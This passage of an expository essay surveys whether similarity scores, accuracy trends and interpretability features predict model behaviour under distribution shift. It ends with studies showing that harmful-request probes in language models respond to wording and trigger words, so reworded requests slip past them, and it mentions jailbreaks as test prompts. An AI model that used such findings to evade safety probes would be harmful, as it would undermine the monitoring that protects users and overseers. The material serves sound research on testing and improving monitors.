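The networks look almost identical, but if each bases its answer only on the second direction, they will give opposite answers whenever the mark and the lungs disagree. At a new hospital where the mark and the lungs agree on only 30% of scans, the first network could still be right every time, while the second would be wrong on 70%. Even CKA recalculated on the new scans would fall only to 0.993.

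The measure also covers only one layer at a time, so two networks could have the same activations in that layer but use them differently in later layers.

A low similarity score can also mislead us. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that small Pythia models trained from different seeds learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words in much the same way over training. But the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that mattered most for this were in different layers in different models. Comparing the models layer by layer might therefore have understated their similarity.

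Another approach, called stitching, runs the early layers of one model and feeds the result into the later layers of another. It tests whether the second model can use the first one's activations, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) applies stitching to McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs. It also discusses a result from Juneja and colleagues, who compared the same models' weights instead of their activations. Two models belong to the same "basin" if we can gradually change one set of weights into the other without performance getting much worse along the way. Sorting the BERTs by basin gave almost the same two groups as sorting them by whether they used the word-overlap shortcut. So comparing weights can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the ordinary score. Someone would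 still have to test at least one model from each basin to find out which group used the shortcut.

There is some evidence that similar activations can produce similar behavior. In the experiment with invented people and cities, the researchers trained two of the weaker Pythia models to make their internal activity resemble that of stronger ones. Doing this in the later layers raised one model's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other's from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. But the researchers changed these models deliberately, so the result doesn't show that a similarity score would have predicted which ones were weak.

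Attempts to predict performance on unfamiliar data from general measures of a model's activations have had mixed results. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 versions of a classifier for radar images and measured how many of the new images produced activations close to those from familiar images. This measure was significantly correlated with accuracy on only one of four datasets, where the correlation was at most 0.36. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between one measure of how widely a model's final activations spread out and its loss, or prediction error, on unfamiliar text. Most of that correlation disappeared after the paper controlled for other differences between the models, and loss on familiar text was the better predictor.

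### When scores are enough

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) presents the strongest evidence that an auditor can often ignore a model's internals. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers. For each kind of shift, they measured the models' accuracy on data from the training source and on data from a new source, then plotted one against the other.

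The points fell close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both accuracies with the function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1, for example. On this scale,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

For several new collections of everyday photographs, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation between models (an R² above 0.99). For satellite images taken several years after the training images, R² was 0.984. Changing the size of a network, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source only moved it along the line.

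Models can fall on the line and still do worse on the new data than on the old. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for a popular collection of small photographs, the slope a is 0.842 and the intercept b is −0.216. A model that scores 95% on the original test should therefore score about 88% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should score about 69%. The line gives a definite number in cases like this, where Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound on error after a shift would allow almost any result.

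Miller and colleagues needed labeled data from the new source to find the line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it from unlabeled data by measuring how often two models give the same answer. If the accuracies of many neural networks lie on a line, the rates of agreement between pairs of them also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

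An auditor can therefore run a collection of networks on old data and on unlabeled new data, measure how often each pair agrees on each dataset, and fit a line to the results. The auditor can then use the same line to forecast each network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. Baek and colleagues improved on this slightly by also using how often each network agreed with the others on the new data. The table gives their results for five shifts, and its last column shows the average gap between the improved forecast and the true accuracy.

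| New test data | R² for accuracy | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | Average error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 1.1 points |
| New everyday photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 2.1 points |
| Later satellite images (fMoW) | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 1.3 points |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.411 | 5.0 points |
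| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 5.5 points |

Where the line fitted well, the average error was about two points or less on seven of eight shifts. If the agreement rates don't lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, which warns users that the method's estimates may be wrong. On the tissue slides, its average error was less than half that of Average Thresholded Confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, but averaging the networks' confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs. Nobody had predicted that agreement would follow accuracy so closely. It doesn't for other kinds of classifier, and Baek and colleagues left the reason for future study.

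D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary scores barely predicted how their 50 image classifiers performed on altered photographs. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' results because the 50 classifiers had almost the same ordinary scores, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent. A line can fit a wide range of models very closely and still be useless for ranking models with nearly equal scores.

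How much models with equal test scores differ under shift matters more to an auditor. D'Amour and colleagues also tested their classifiers on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so one forecast would have worked for all 50 classifiers. But on the pixelated photographs, it would not have been unusual for two of the classifiers to differ by five points.

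### Where the line breaks

The tissue slides are the clearest exception Miller and colleagues found. Models had to detect tumors in slides from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its tissue differently. Among models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new slides ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

To explain why lines appear at all, Miller and colleagues analyzed a simple case. Inputs with one label cluster around a point μ, those with the other label cluster around −μ, and each cluster has a spread of σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread by γ and moves each cluster's center a distance β along some direction Δ, in opposite senses for the two labels. For a classifier that adds up its inputs with weights θ, the accuracy works out as

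Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · u, where u = θ·Δ/‖θ‖

The number u lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. If Δ is random and the inputs have thousands of dimensions, u is close to zero for any classifier chosen without knowledge of the shift, which leaves only the first term, a straight line.

The second term suggests what separates the two kinds of shift. We can think of u as how much the model relies on whatever the shift changes. Scores are enough to predict performance under the shift if models with the same score have about the same u, even if they all get much worse. If their values of u differ, the points scatter, as they do for the tissue slides. If higher-scoring models rely more on something that becomes misleading under the shift, the line can slope downwards.

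A downward slope is easy to produce with a shortcut. Suppose an X-ray shows two cues to a disease, the lungs and a hospital's mark. Both are noisy, their errors are unrelated, and either one alone would allow 95% accuracy in training. At a new hospital, the mark alone would allow only 30%. Three models that combine the cues by adding them up would then score as follows:

| Weight on the mark, compared with the lungs | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at the new hospital |
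|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Half | 98.6% | 89% |
| Equal | 99% | 79% |

Choosing the model with the best test score would mean choosing the one that does worst at the new hospital. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyzes the same effect mathematically. In its analysis, learning the shortcut can reduce error on familiar data but doesn't help once the shortcut and the real cue vary independently. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data can also reverse the slope when the inputs contain many irrelevant features, and that shortcuts make this more likely by crowding out the features that matter.

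But shortcuts don't fully explain when the line breaks. If every model uses a shortcut to the same extent, they will all be equally wrong, and a forecast based on one will be right about the rest. This happened with the passive sentences in HANS, where agreement between models also gave no warning of the errors. Each of the 100 BERTs was wrong on at least 96% of those pairs, and there are only two possible answers, so any two must have agreed on at least 92%. That is close to their 93.1% agreement on ordinary examples, where their accuracy was 84%.

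Models can also scatter without any obvious shortcut. Miller and colleagues found a poor fit (R² = 0.44) when they added random noise to photographs, equally strong in every direction. R² rose to 0.93 when they shaped the noise to match the photographs' natural variation. Equal noise swamps the directions in which photographs normally vary little, so it probably does the most harm to models that use those directions, even if the information in them is relevant.

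The models could plausibly be using staining as a shortcut on the tissue slides, but this is unproven. Altering the training images more aggressively reduced the scatter but didn't remove it. Miller and colleagues suggest that some of the scatter may arise because images from the same slide are so alike that a large test set behaves like a much smaller one.

Later work has shown that an auditor's choice of score matters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows a model through training and compares its accuracy with its perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the right answers. On familiar data, the two improved together, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the version with the best accuracy had some of the worst perplexity, because the model had become more confident even where it was wrong.

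Success on one unfamiliar test doesn't guarantee success on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often researchers can prove that tiny changes to an input won't change a network's answer. They can prove this much more often for networks trained from some random seeds than from others. For handwritten digits, this advantage carried over almost perfectly to a second test set, with correlations of at least 0.966, but for photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) recommends that before comparing two tests, researchers remove the part of each score that performance on familiar data would predict. Otherwise, any two tests will seem related because some models are better at everything.

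An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can test for it by measuring accuracy separately on examples where the cue points to the right answer, where it is absent, and where it points to the wrong answer. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports these accuracies for two text classifiers. The first, which had learned to use a misleading cue, scored 87.0%, 75.9% and 57.4%. The second, trained by invariant risk minimization, scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. The first has the higher simple average, about 73% to 70%, but it is about 10 points less accurate when the cue points to the wrong answer.

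Splitting the examples works only if someone has thought of the cue and can find it in the data. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with shifts in variables that a language model can't pick up from its input. When the information is in the text but the model doesn't represent it, a different model might do better. If the information isn't in the text, comparing models won't reveal the problem, because they all receive the same words whichever answer is right.

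## What experiments on forecasting from internals found

When two models have the same score, an auditor might look inside them for a sign of how each will behave on unfamiliar data. Researchers seldom check whether such signs are reliable, and usually test an interpretation with ablations on familiar kinds of input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues tested whether these signs predict how models behave on unfamiliar data.

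### Strings that fit two rules

They trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Two rules give the right label for every training string. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j brackets, and let n be the length of the string. Under the counting rule, a string is true if

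o(n) = c(n)

Under the nesting rule, it must also satisfy

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Half of the training strings, such as "(())()", satisfied both rules. The other half, such as "(()))", satisfied neither. The unfamiliar test set had 1,000 strings like "())(", which contains two brackets of each kind in the wrong order. The counting rule makes these strings true and the nesting rule makes them false.

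The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. They trained each combination 15 times, with different starting weights and orders of examples. All 270 networks labelled at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly, so their scores did not help predict which rule each would follow.

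On the unfamiliar strings, the networks formed three groups. One group followed the counting rule, including 66 networks that called every string true. Another tended to follow the nesting rule, but less consistently. Only 28 networks called at least 90% of the strings false, and three of those called all of them false. The last group, of 18 networks, called a string true if its first bracket was an opening one.

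Testing those 18 networks on familiar strings could not have revealed this first-symbol rule, because the rule mislabels half of the false strings there and the networks got nearly all of them right. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to go through a first-symbol phase during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from that phase, and that the 18 networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others.

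### An attention pattern that predicts the rule

An attention head gives each position in the input a weight, which determines how much that position contributes. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its label.

A position j is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point (o(j) < c(j)). In "())(", only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its weights on the violations from its weights on the other brackets. For example, if a head gives those four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 separates the violation from the rest. The head also counts as tracking violations if the higher weights are on the other brackets. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other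 brackets.

Li and colleagues found these heads using only familiar strings, and predicted that a network with at least one of them would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the unfamiliar strings as false. But 32% of the networks that classified most of them as false had no such head. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none followed the nesting rule.

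They then compared the head with two other predictors. One used each network's training settings (its depth, number of heads and weight decay), and the other used five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. These statistics can be calculated without counting brackets or knowing what nesting is. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on held-out networks, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting group above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5.

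| Predictor | Networks with a mix of training settings | Networks with a depth and weight decay not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

An auditor who had already seen how networks with the same training settings behave would have predicted each network's behavior best from those settings alone. For a new combination of settings, knowing the settings was nearly useless, but the internals still helped.

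The attention statistics did slightly better than the head in both tests, so the forecasts didn't depend on the idea of nesting. But Li and colleagues had to fit the statistics to networks whose later behavior they already knew, while someone who had thought of the two rules could, in principle, have guessed what a hierarchical head meant after seeing only one such head.

### Disabling the heads

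If a network follows the nesting rule because its heads track violations, disabling the heads should make it follow the rule less reliably. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the positions available to it. Other researchers had shown that a Transformer can check for nesting with uniform attention, so this change doesn't make the rule impossible to follow.

The effect depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only when the string ends on a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. The unfamiliar strings all end with equal counts, so on them a sign-matching head attends more to positions that aren't violations. Networks with either type of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. Flattening the attention made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule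 less and networks with sign-matching heads follow it more. Li and colleagues found the same pattern, though weaker, when they flattened one head at a time.

A head can therefore indicate that a network follows a rule even though the head works against that rule. But this result comes from sorting the heads by their behavior on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behavior on familiar strings, disabling either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less, as expected under a simple causal account. The results may differ partly because some heads change type between the two kinds of data. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on the unfamiliar ones.

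Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. The effect on a network's accuracy on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. An auditor who disables a component and sees no change on familiar data therefore has only weak evidence that the component won't matter after a shift.

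### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues ran a second test on 79 networks that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" On the familiar sentences, a network can get this right by moving to the front either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". The networks had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings didn't help with forecasting.

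The predictor was again an attention head. Just before the question begins, it gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head in their first three layers, and about 76% of those 59 followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Networks with such a head made up 85% of all the networks that followed the rule.

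These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every network would have been right 67% of the time, and predicting it only for networks with the head would have been right about 72% of the time, a small improvement. The head's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the five attention statistics. Disabling these heads changed the networks' behavior on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads helped to predict the rule but seemed to do little to produce it.

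### Locating a variable that the model uses

A different approach is to study one model and predict which of its answers will be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They argue that the best predictors are the internal variables the model uses to reach its answers.

In one task, the model reads an unfinished passage such as "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the office. Anna decided to give a book to" and must complete it with the name that isn't repeated. According to earlier research, language models do this by determining whether the answer is the first or second name, then retrieving the name from that position. If so, the position should be recorded somewhere in the activations.

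Huang and colleagues look for it with an interchange intervention. They run the model on a base sentence, such as the one about Anna and Ben, where the answer is the second name, and on a source sentence about Carl and Dana, where the answer is the first name, Carl. Then they run the base sentence again, but replace part of its activations with the corresponding part from the source. If that part carries only the position, the model should now answer "Anna", the first name in the base sentence, which was not the answer to either sentence before the swap.

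The replacement activations are

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

where the matrix Q picks out a small set of directions and I is the identity matrix. The first term keeps everything in the base activations except those directions, and the second fills them in from the source. A search procedure adjusts Q to make the swaps produce the expected answers as often as possible. The share of swaps that do so is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

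### Using the variable to predict errors

Huang and colleagues then use the variable in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, the new prompt is the source, and the bases are familiar prompts they know the model answers correctly. Suppose the model answers "Japan" when asked which country a city is in. They copy the country variable from that run into prompts about cities elsewhere. If the model then answers "Japan" to those prompts too, the original answer probably came through the usual mechanism, so they predict that it was right. The average result over many base prompts estimates P(Y | V), the probability of answer Y given the variable's value V, whatever else is in the prompt.

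Value probing takes less compute. The researchers use familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to train a probe to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". For a new prompt, the score is the probability the probe gives its most likely value. A low score means that the activations fall between the usual values or outside their normal range, so the researchers predict an error.

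Neither method needs examples of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared both with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the words of its answer, and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

There were five tasks, and two shifts for each:

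- For the task about the repeated name, the researchers used Chinese names or reworded the prompt as a story with a question.
- The model had to say whether an item's price fell within a range. They changed the currency symbol or added typos.
- The model had to name the country of a city. They changed the language of the template, or used two worked examples from the same country.
- For multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, they relabelled the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added an option E that said "The correct answer is A".
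- The model had been told to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, then had to name the book a passage came from. They used longer passages or reworded the question.

The researchers chose changes to the prompts that would lower the model's accuracy without changing the task, and accuracy fell by 1 to 27 percentage points. They didn't know what was in the model's training data, so they defined a shift relative to how the model solves the task. Some of the changed prompts might therefore resemble the training data.

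On familiar prompts, simpler methods often did better than counterfactual simulation. An ordinary probe on the last word of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955 for prices and 0.940 for Harry Potter, compared with 0.907 and 0.919 for counterfactual simulation. For the exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Counterfactual simulation did better on the repeated names, scoring 0.999 compared with 0.935 for confidence.

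The differences were much larger after a shift. The table covers seven of the ten shifts. For confidence, it shows the best result from four methods of calculation, which favors confidence because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which method to use. For counterfactual simulation, it shows the better result where the researchers report two versions.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe on last word | Counterfactual simulation |
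|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Repeated name: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries: both examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

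The last-word probe's score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed, so what the probe had learned about right answers depended largely on the familiar prompts. When the researchers reworded the repeated-name task as a story, its score was 0.444, worse than guessing. Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages and came close to it on several other shifts.

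Value probing had weaker results. It scored 0.805 on the reworded repeated-name task, compared with 0.650 for the best confidence score, but only 0.611 on the Chinese names. Over all ten shifts it averaged 0.745, while the simplest confidence score averaged 0.723.

Confidence seems to be good enough when the shift is mild. In a further experiment on countries, Huang and colleagues varied where the two worked examples came from. When both were from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.933, about the same as counterfactual simulation's 0.932. When both were from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The AUROC for confidence dropped to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation's was still 0.931.

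These results are good evidence that internals can help predict errors, at least when someone has already worked out how the model does the task. Huang and colleagues took their accounts of the mechanisms from earlier research. They had only a partial account for the exam questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format. Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute because it runs the model many times for each prediction, so the researchers didn't try it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

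### Harder problems and newer models

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition to make similar forecasts about much harder tasks. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as new variable names, irrelevant information or typos. They must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. The organizers' own tests suggest that such changes are a real problem for capable models. On one problem, for example, typos reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%.

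For the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the organizers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, give or take 7.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned reached 69%, give or take 10 points. Entrants may use activations, output probabilities or other statistics, so the results could show whether internals improve on predictions from confidence alone for problems of this kind. According to the challenge's website, entries close on October 25, 2026, and a workshop follows on December 11.

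*Inside-Out* (2026) applies a similar idea to image models. It proposes measures based on circuits, the causal connections between a model's internal components, for choosing between models before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. Neither use requires labelled images from the new setting. Its argument for them is that confidence and forecasts from test scores use only a model's outputs.

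### Does a predictive feature have to be used?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behavior. Li and colleagues argue that a feature can do so even if the model doesn't use it. They point out that geneticists have linked red hair with tolerance of painkillers, so hair color can help predict how a patient will respond even if it has no effect on the response. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, an earlier workshop paper by members of the same team (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), made the same case, challenging the idea that only causal interventions can explain a model's behavior.

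Huang and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct test of their claim, because they trained the same kind of probe on different parts of the activations. Some probes used causal variables, which are part of the model's mechanism for the task, and others used background variables, which are not. Averaged over the ten shifts, the AUROC was 0.78 for the causal variables and 0.68 for the background ones. The causal variables did better on seven shifts. The background variables did better on the reworded repeated-name task, by 0.749 to 0.665, and very slightly better on two others. Features that the model uses causally are therefore more likely to give better predictions, but they don't always do so.

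Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly affected the model's answers but predicted its errors poorly, so causal use isn't enough by itself. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it then answers correctly. For example, if the model reads a city's name correctly every time, that step can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, even though the model needs the step to answer.

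Differences in when each team measures its predictor explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues measure theirs on familiar data and use it to compare networks. For that purpose, the head only has to be more common in networks that follow the nesting rule, even if it behaves differently after the shift. This could be true whether the head helps carry out the rule or is just a by-product of learning it.

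Huang and colleagues measure their variable on the unfamiliar prompt itself. A background feature may have correlated with right answers on familiar prompts only by coincidence, as grass did with cows, and a shift can break that correlation. A variable the model has to compute to get the answer is more likely to stay connected to it.

To find a correlation like Li and colleagues', an auditor needs many similar networks whose behavior after the shift is already known, and no one will train 270 copies of a large commercial model. The correlation may also be weaker for networks trained differently, as it was when the head's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Huang and colleagues' methods need only one model, but they require an account of its mechanism and can't be used to make a prediction until the new prompt exists. Li and colleagues can use the head to predict earlier, although they already knew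 which two rules to choose between.

### A misleading input built from a mechanism

Researchers can also use a mechanism they have found in a model to find an input that the model will handle badly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives its input as a sequence of numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Nothing in the sequence marks how many characters each contains, but the model still learns to break lines in the right places.

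In their main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long. The current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would add nine, counting the space before it. That would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new one. Gurnee and colleagues found that several attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and later parts of the model compare that room with the length of the next word.

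The model records the count in a six-dimensional subspace of its activations. Replacing the activations there with those typical of another count changed the model's decision about the line break. Erasing the subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

They then looked at what the counting heads do in a wider range of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break back to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attended to "@@" instead. This symbol marks the start of a section, where it may make sense to restart the count. The researchers expected the heads to attend to "@@" in ordinary prose too. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line, the heads did attend to it, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

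To test whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs changed the line break's original probability of 0.79 only moderately and left it as the most likely continuation. The few that changed it substantially were mostly pairs used in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away also tended to lower the probability more. "@@" had a similar effect when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

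The forecast was correct, and it identified a specific error that ordinary test passages would be unlikely to reveal. The mechanism alone wasn't enough to make it. Gurnee and colleagues had to run the heads on other kinds of text to learn that "@@" affected them, and they chose that symbol because they knew what it means in records of code. The experiment doesn't give an error rate, which would depend on how often such symbols appear in prose with fixed line lengths. The heads' response to "@@" is somewhat like the frog's response to the pellet, since both responses normally work but go wrong outside their usual surroundings.

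### What the features tracked

Most of the features in these experiments tracked properties of the input rather than of the world outside it. Examples are whether a string of brackets is nested, which auxiliary is the main one in a sentence, and how many characters a line contains. When "@@" disrupts the character count, the model's mistake is also about the text.

In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues chose to measure accuracy by the nesting rule. A network that follows the counting rule is wrong only if someone wanted it to check nesting.

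The same is true of much of Huang and colleagues' study. The price task depends on numbers in the prompt, and the repeated-name task depends on names in it. For the exam questions, the variable they located was an option's position in the list, although which option was correct could depend on facts about law or chemistry.

The country task comes closest to testing whether the variable tracks something in the world, because a prompt can't change which country a city is in. But the shifts altered only the language of the template and the worked examples. In nearly every case, a city's actual country was presumably also the one people usually write beside its name, so the study can't show which of the two the variable tracked.

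The difference would matter if a city changed hands after the model was trained, as with Williams's example of a capital that moves. The model would probably reach the old answer through its usual mechanism, so counterfactual simulation would rate that answer as reliable even though it was wrong. The method gets its information about the world from familiar answers that people have already checked, and those answers can go out of date when the facts change.

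None of these studies compares narrow with wide descriptions as predictors. Li and colleagues come closest, with two ways of summarizing attention. The five statistics describe how a head distributes its attention, but not what the brackets are or how they are nested. The definition of a hierarchical head relates that attention to a property of the string. The two summaries predicted about equally well, with the statistics slightly better on brackets and the hierarchical head slightly better on English questions.

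This is weak evidence for Fodor's side, because neither description mentions anything beyond the string. Fodor could accept both under his formality condition, since the order of brackets is a matter of form. A direct test would give the same feature two labels, such as "the country the city is in" and "the country people usually write beside the city's name". Researchers would then use each label to predict the model's answers about cities where the two countries differ, and compare both forecasts with one made from the activations alone.

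## When a feature's label stops being true

To find out which of two labels fits a feature, researchers need inputs that one label fits and the other doesn't, and familiar data may contain very few. Suppose an auditor trains a probe to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones and calls the resulting direction "harmful request". The two sets of requests probably also differ in wording, length and punctuation, and the direction may track any of these instead.

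### Separating properties that coincide

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind in *False Sense of Security*, using activations from several language models, usually taken from the last layer at the end of each prompt. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the collections used for training.

The researchers suspected that the probes were responding to the form of the requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, keeping their meaning but not the form of the harmful requests.

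This gives three of the four combinations of harm and form. The table shows results for one collection of harmful requests and one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| | Same form as the harmful collection | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "How to make a bomb": nearly always flagged | "Write a scene where a chemist explains his bomb": not part of the experiment |
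| Harmless | "How to make a bread": flagged 79% of the time | "I'd like to bake bread this weekend": flagged 4% of the time |

A probe that followed harm would flag only the harmful requests (top row), while one that followed form would flag only the requests in the old form (left column), including harmless ones. The results in the bottom row clearly favor form. Across three models and four collections of harmful requests, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless requests that kept the old form.

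The empty cell matters because harmful requests in an unfamiliar form are the ones an auditor would most want to catch. The nearest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on two others. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests, but the collections differ in more than form, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of form.

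The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that used alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, so a classifier could easily do well on the original test without detecting harm.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instructional patterns and trigger words rather than harmfulness, which is a little too strong. In the table, about a fifth of the requests were not flagged when only their content changed, so content had some influence. The experiment also tested only the directions these probes found, and the same models might contain others that track harm more closely.

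The table doesn't show whether the model uses the probe's direction, so the last step is to intervene on it. An auditor could take a bomb request that the model refuses and change only the activation along that direction, setting it to its value for the reworded bread request. If the model then complied, its refusal would depend on that direction, and the auditor could expect it to refuse some harmless requests that have the wrong form. If the model still refused, the auditor would need a different feature to predict refusals.

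### A better probe with the same label

Other probes for harmful requests have done much better. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe for harmful intent in the language model Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The prompts included new jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

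The training data probably explain much of the difference. Smith and colleagues had removed several formatting differences between their harmful and harmless collections and had put harmful-sounding text inside some harmless requests, for example by asking how many words it contained. This made harmful-sounding words a less reliable sign of harm in training, so a probe was more likely to learn to rely on something else.

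The two teams also measured different things. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while Wang and colleagues' accuracy depends on a threshold. If every score drops on new data, a probe can still rank the prompts perfectly but miss all the harmful ones. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another. Its probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

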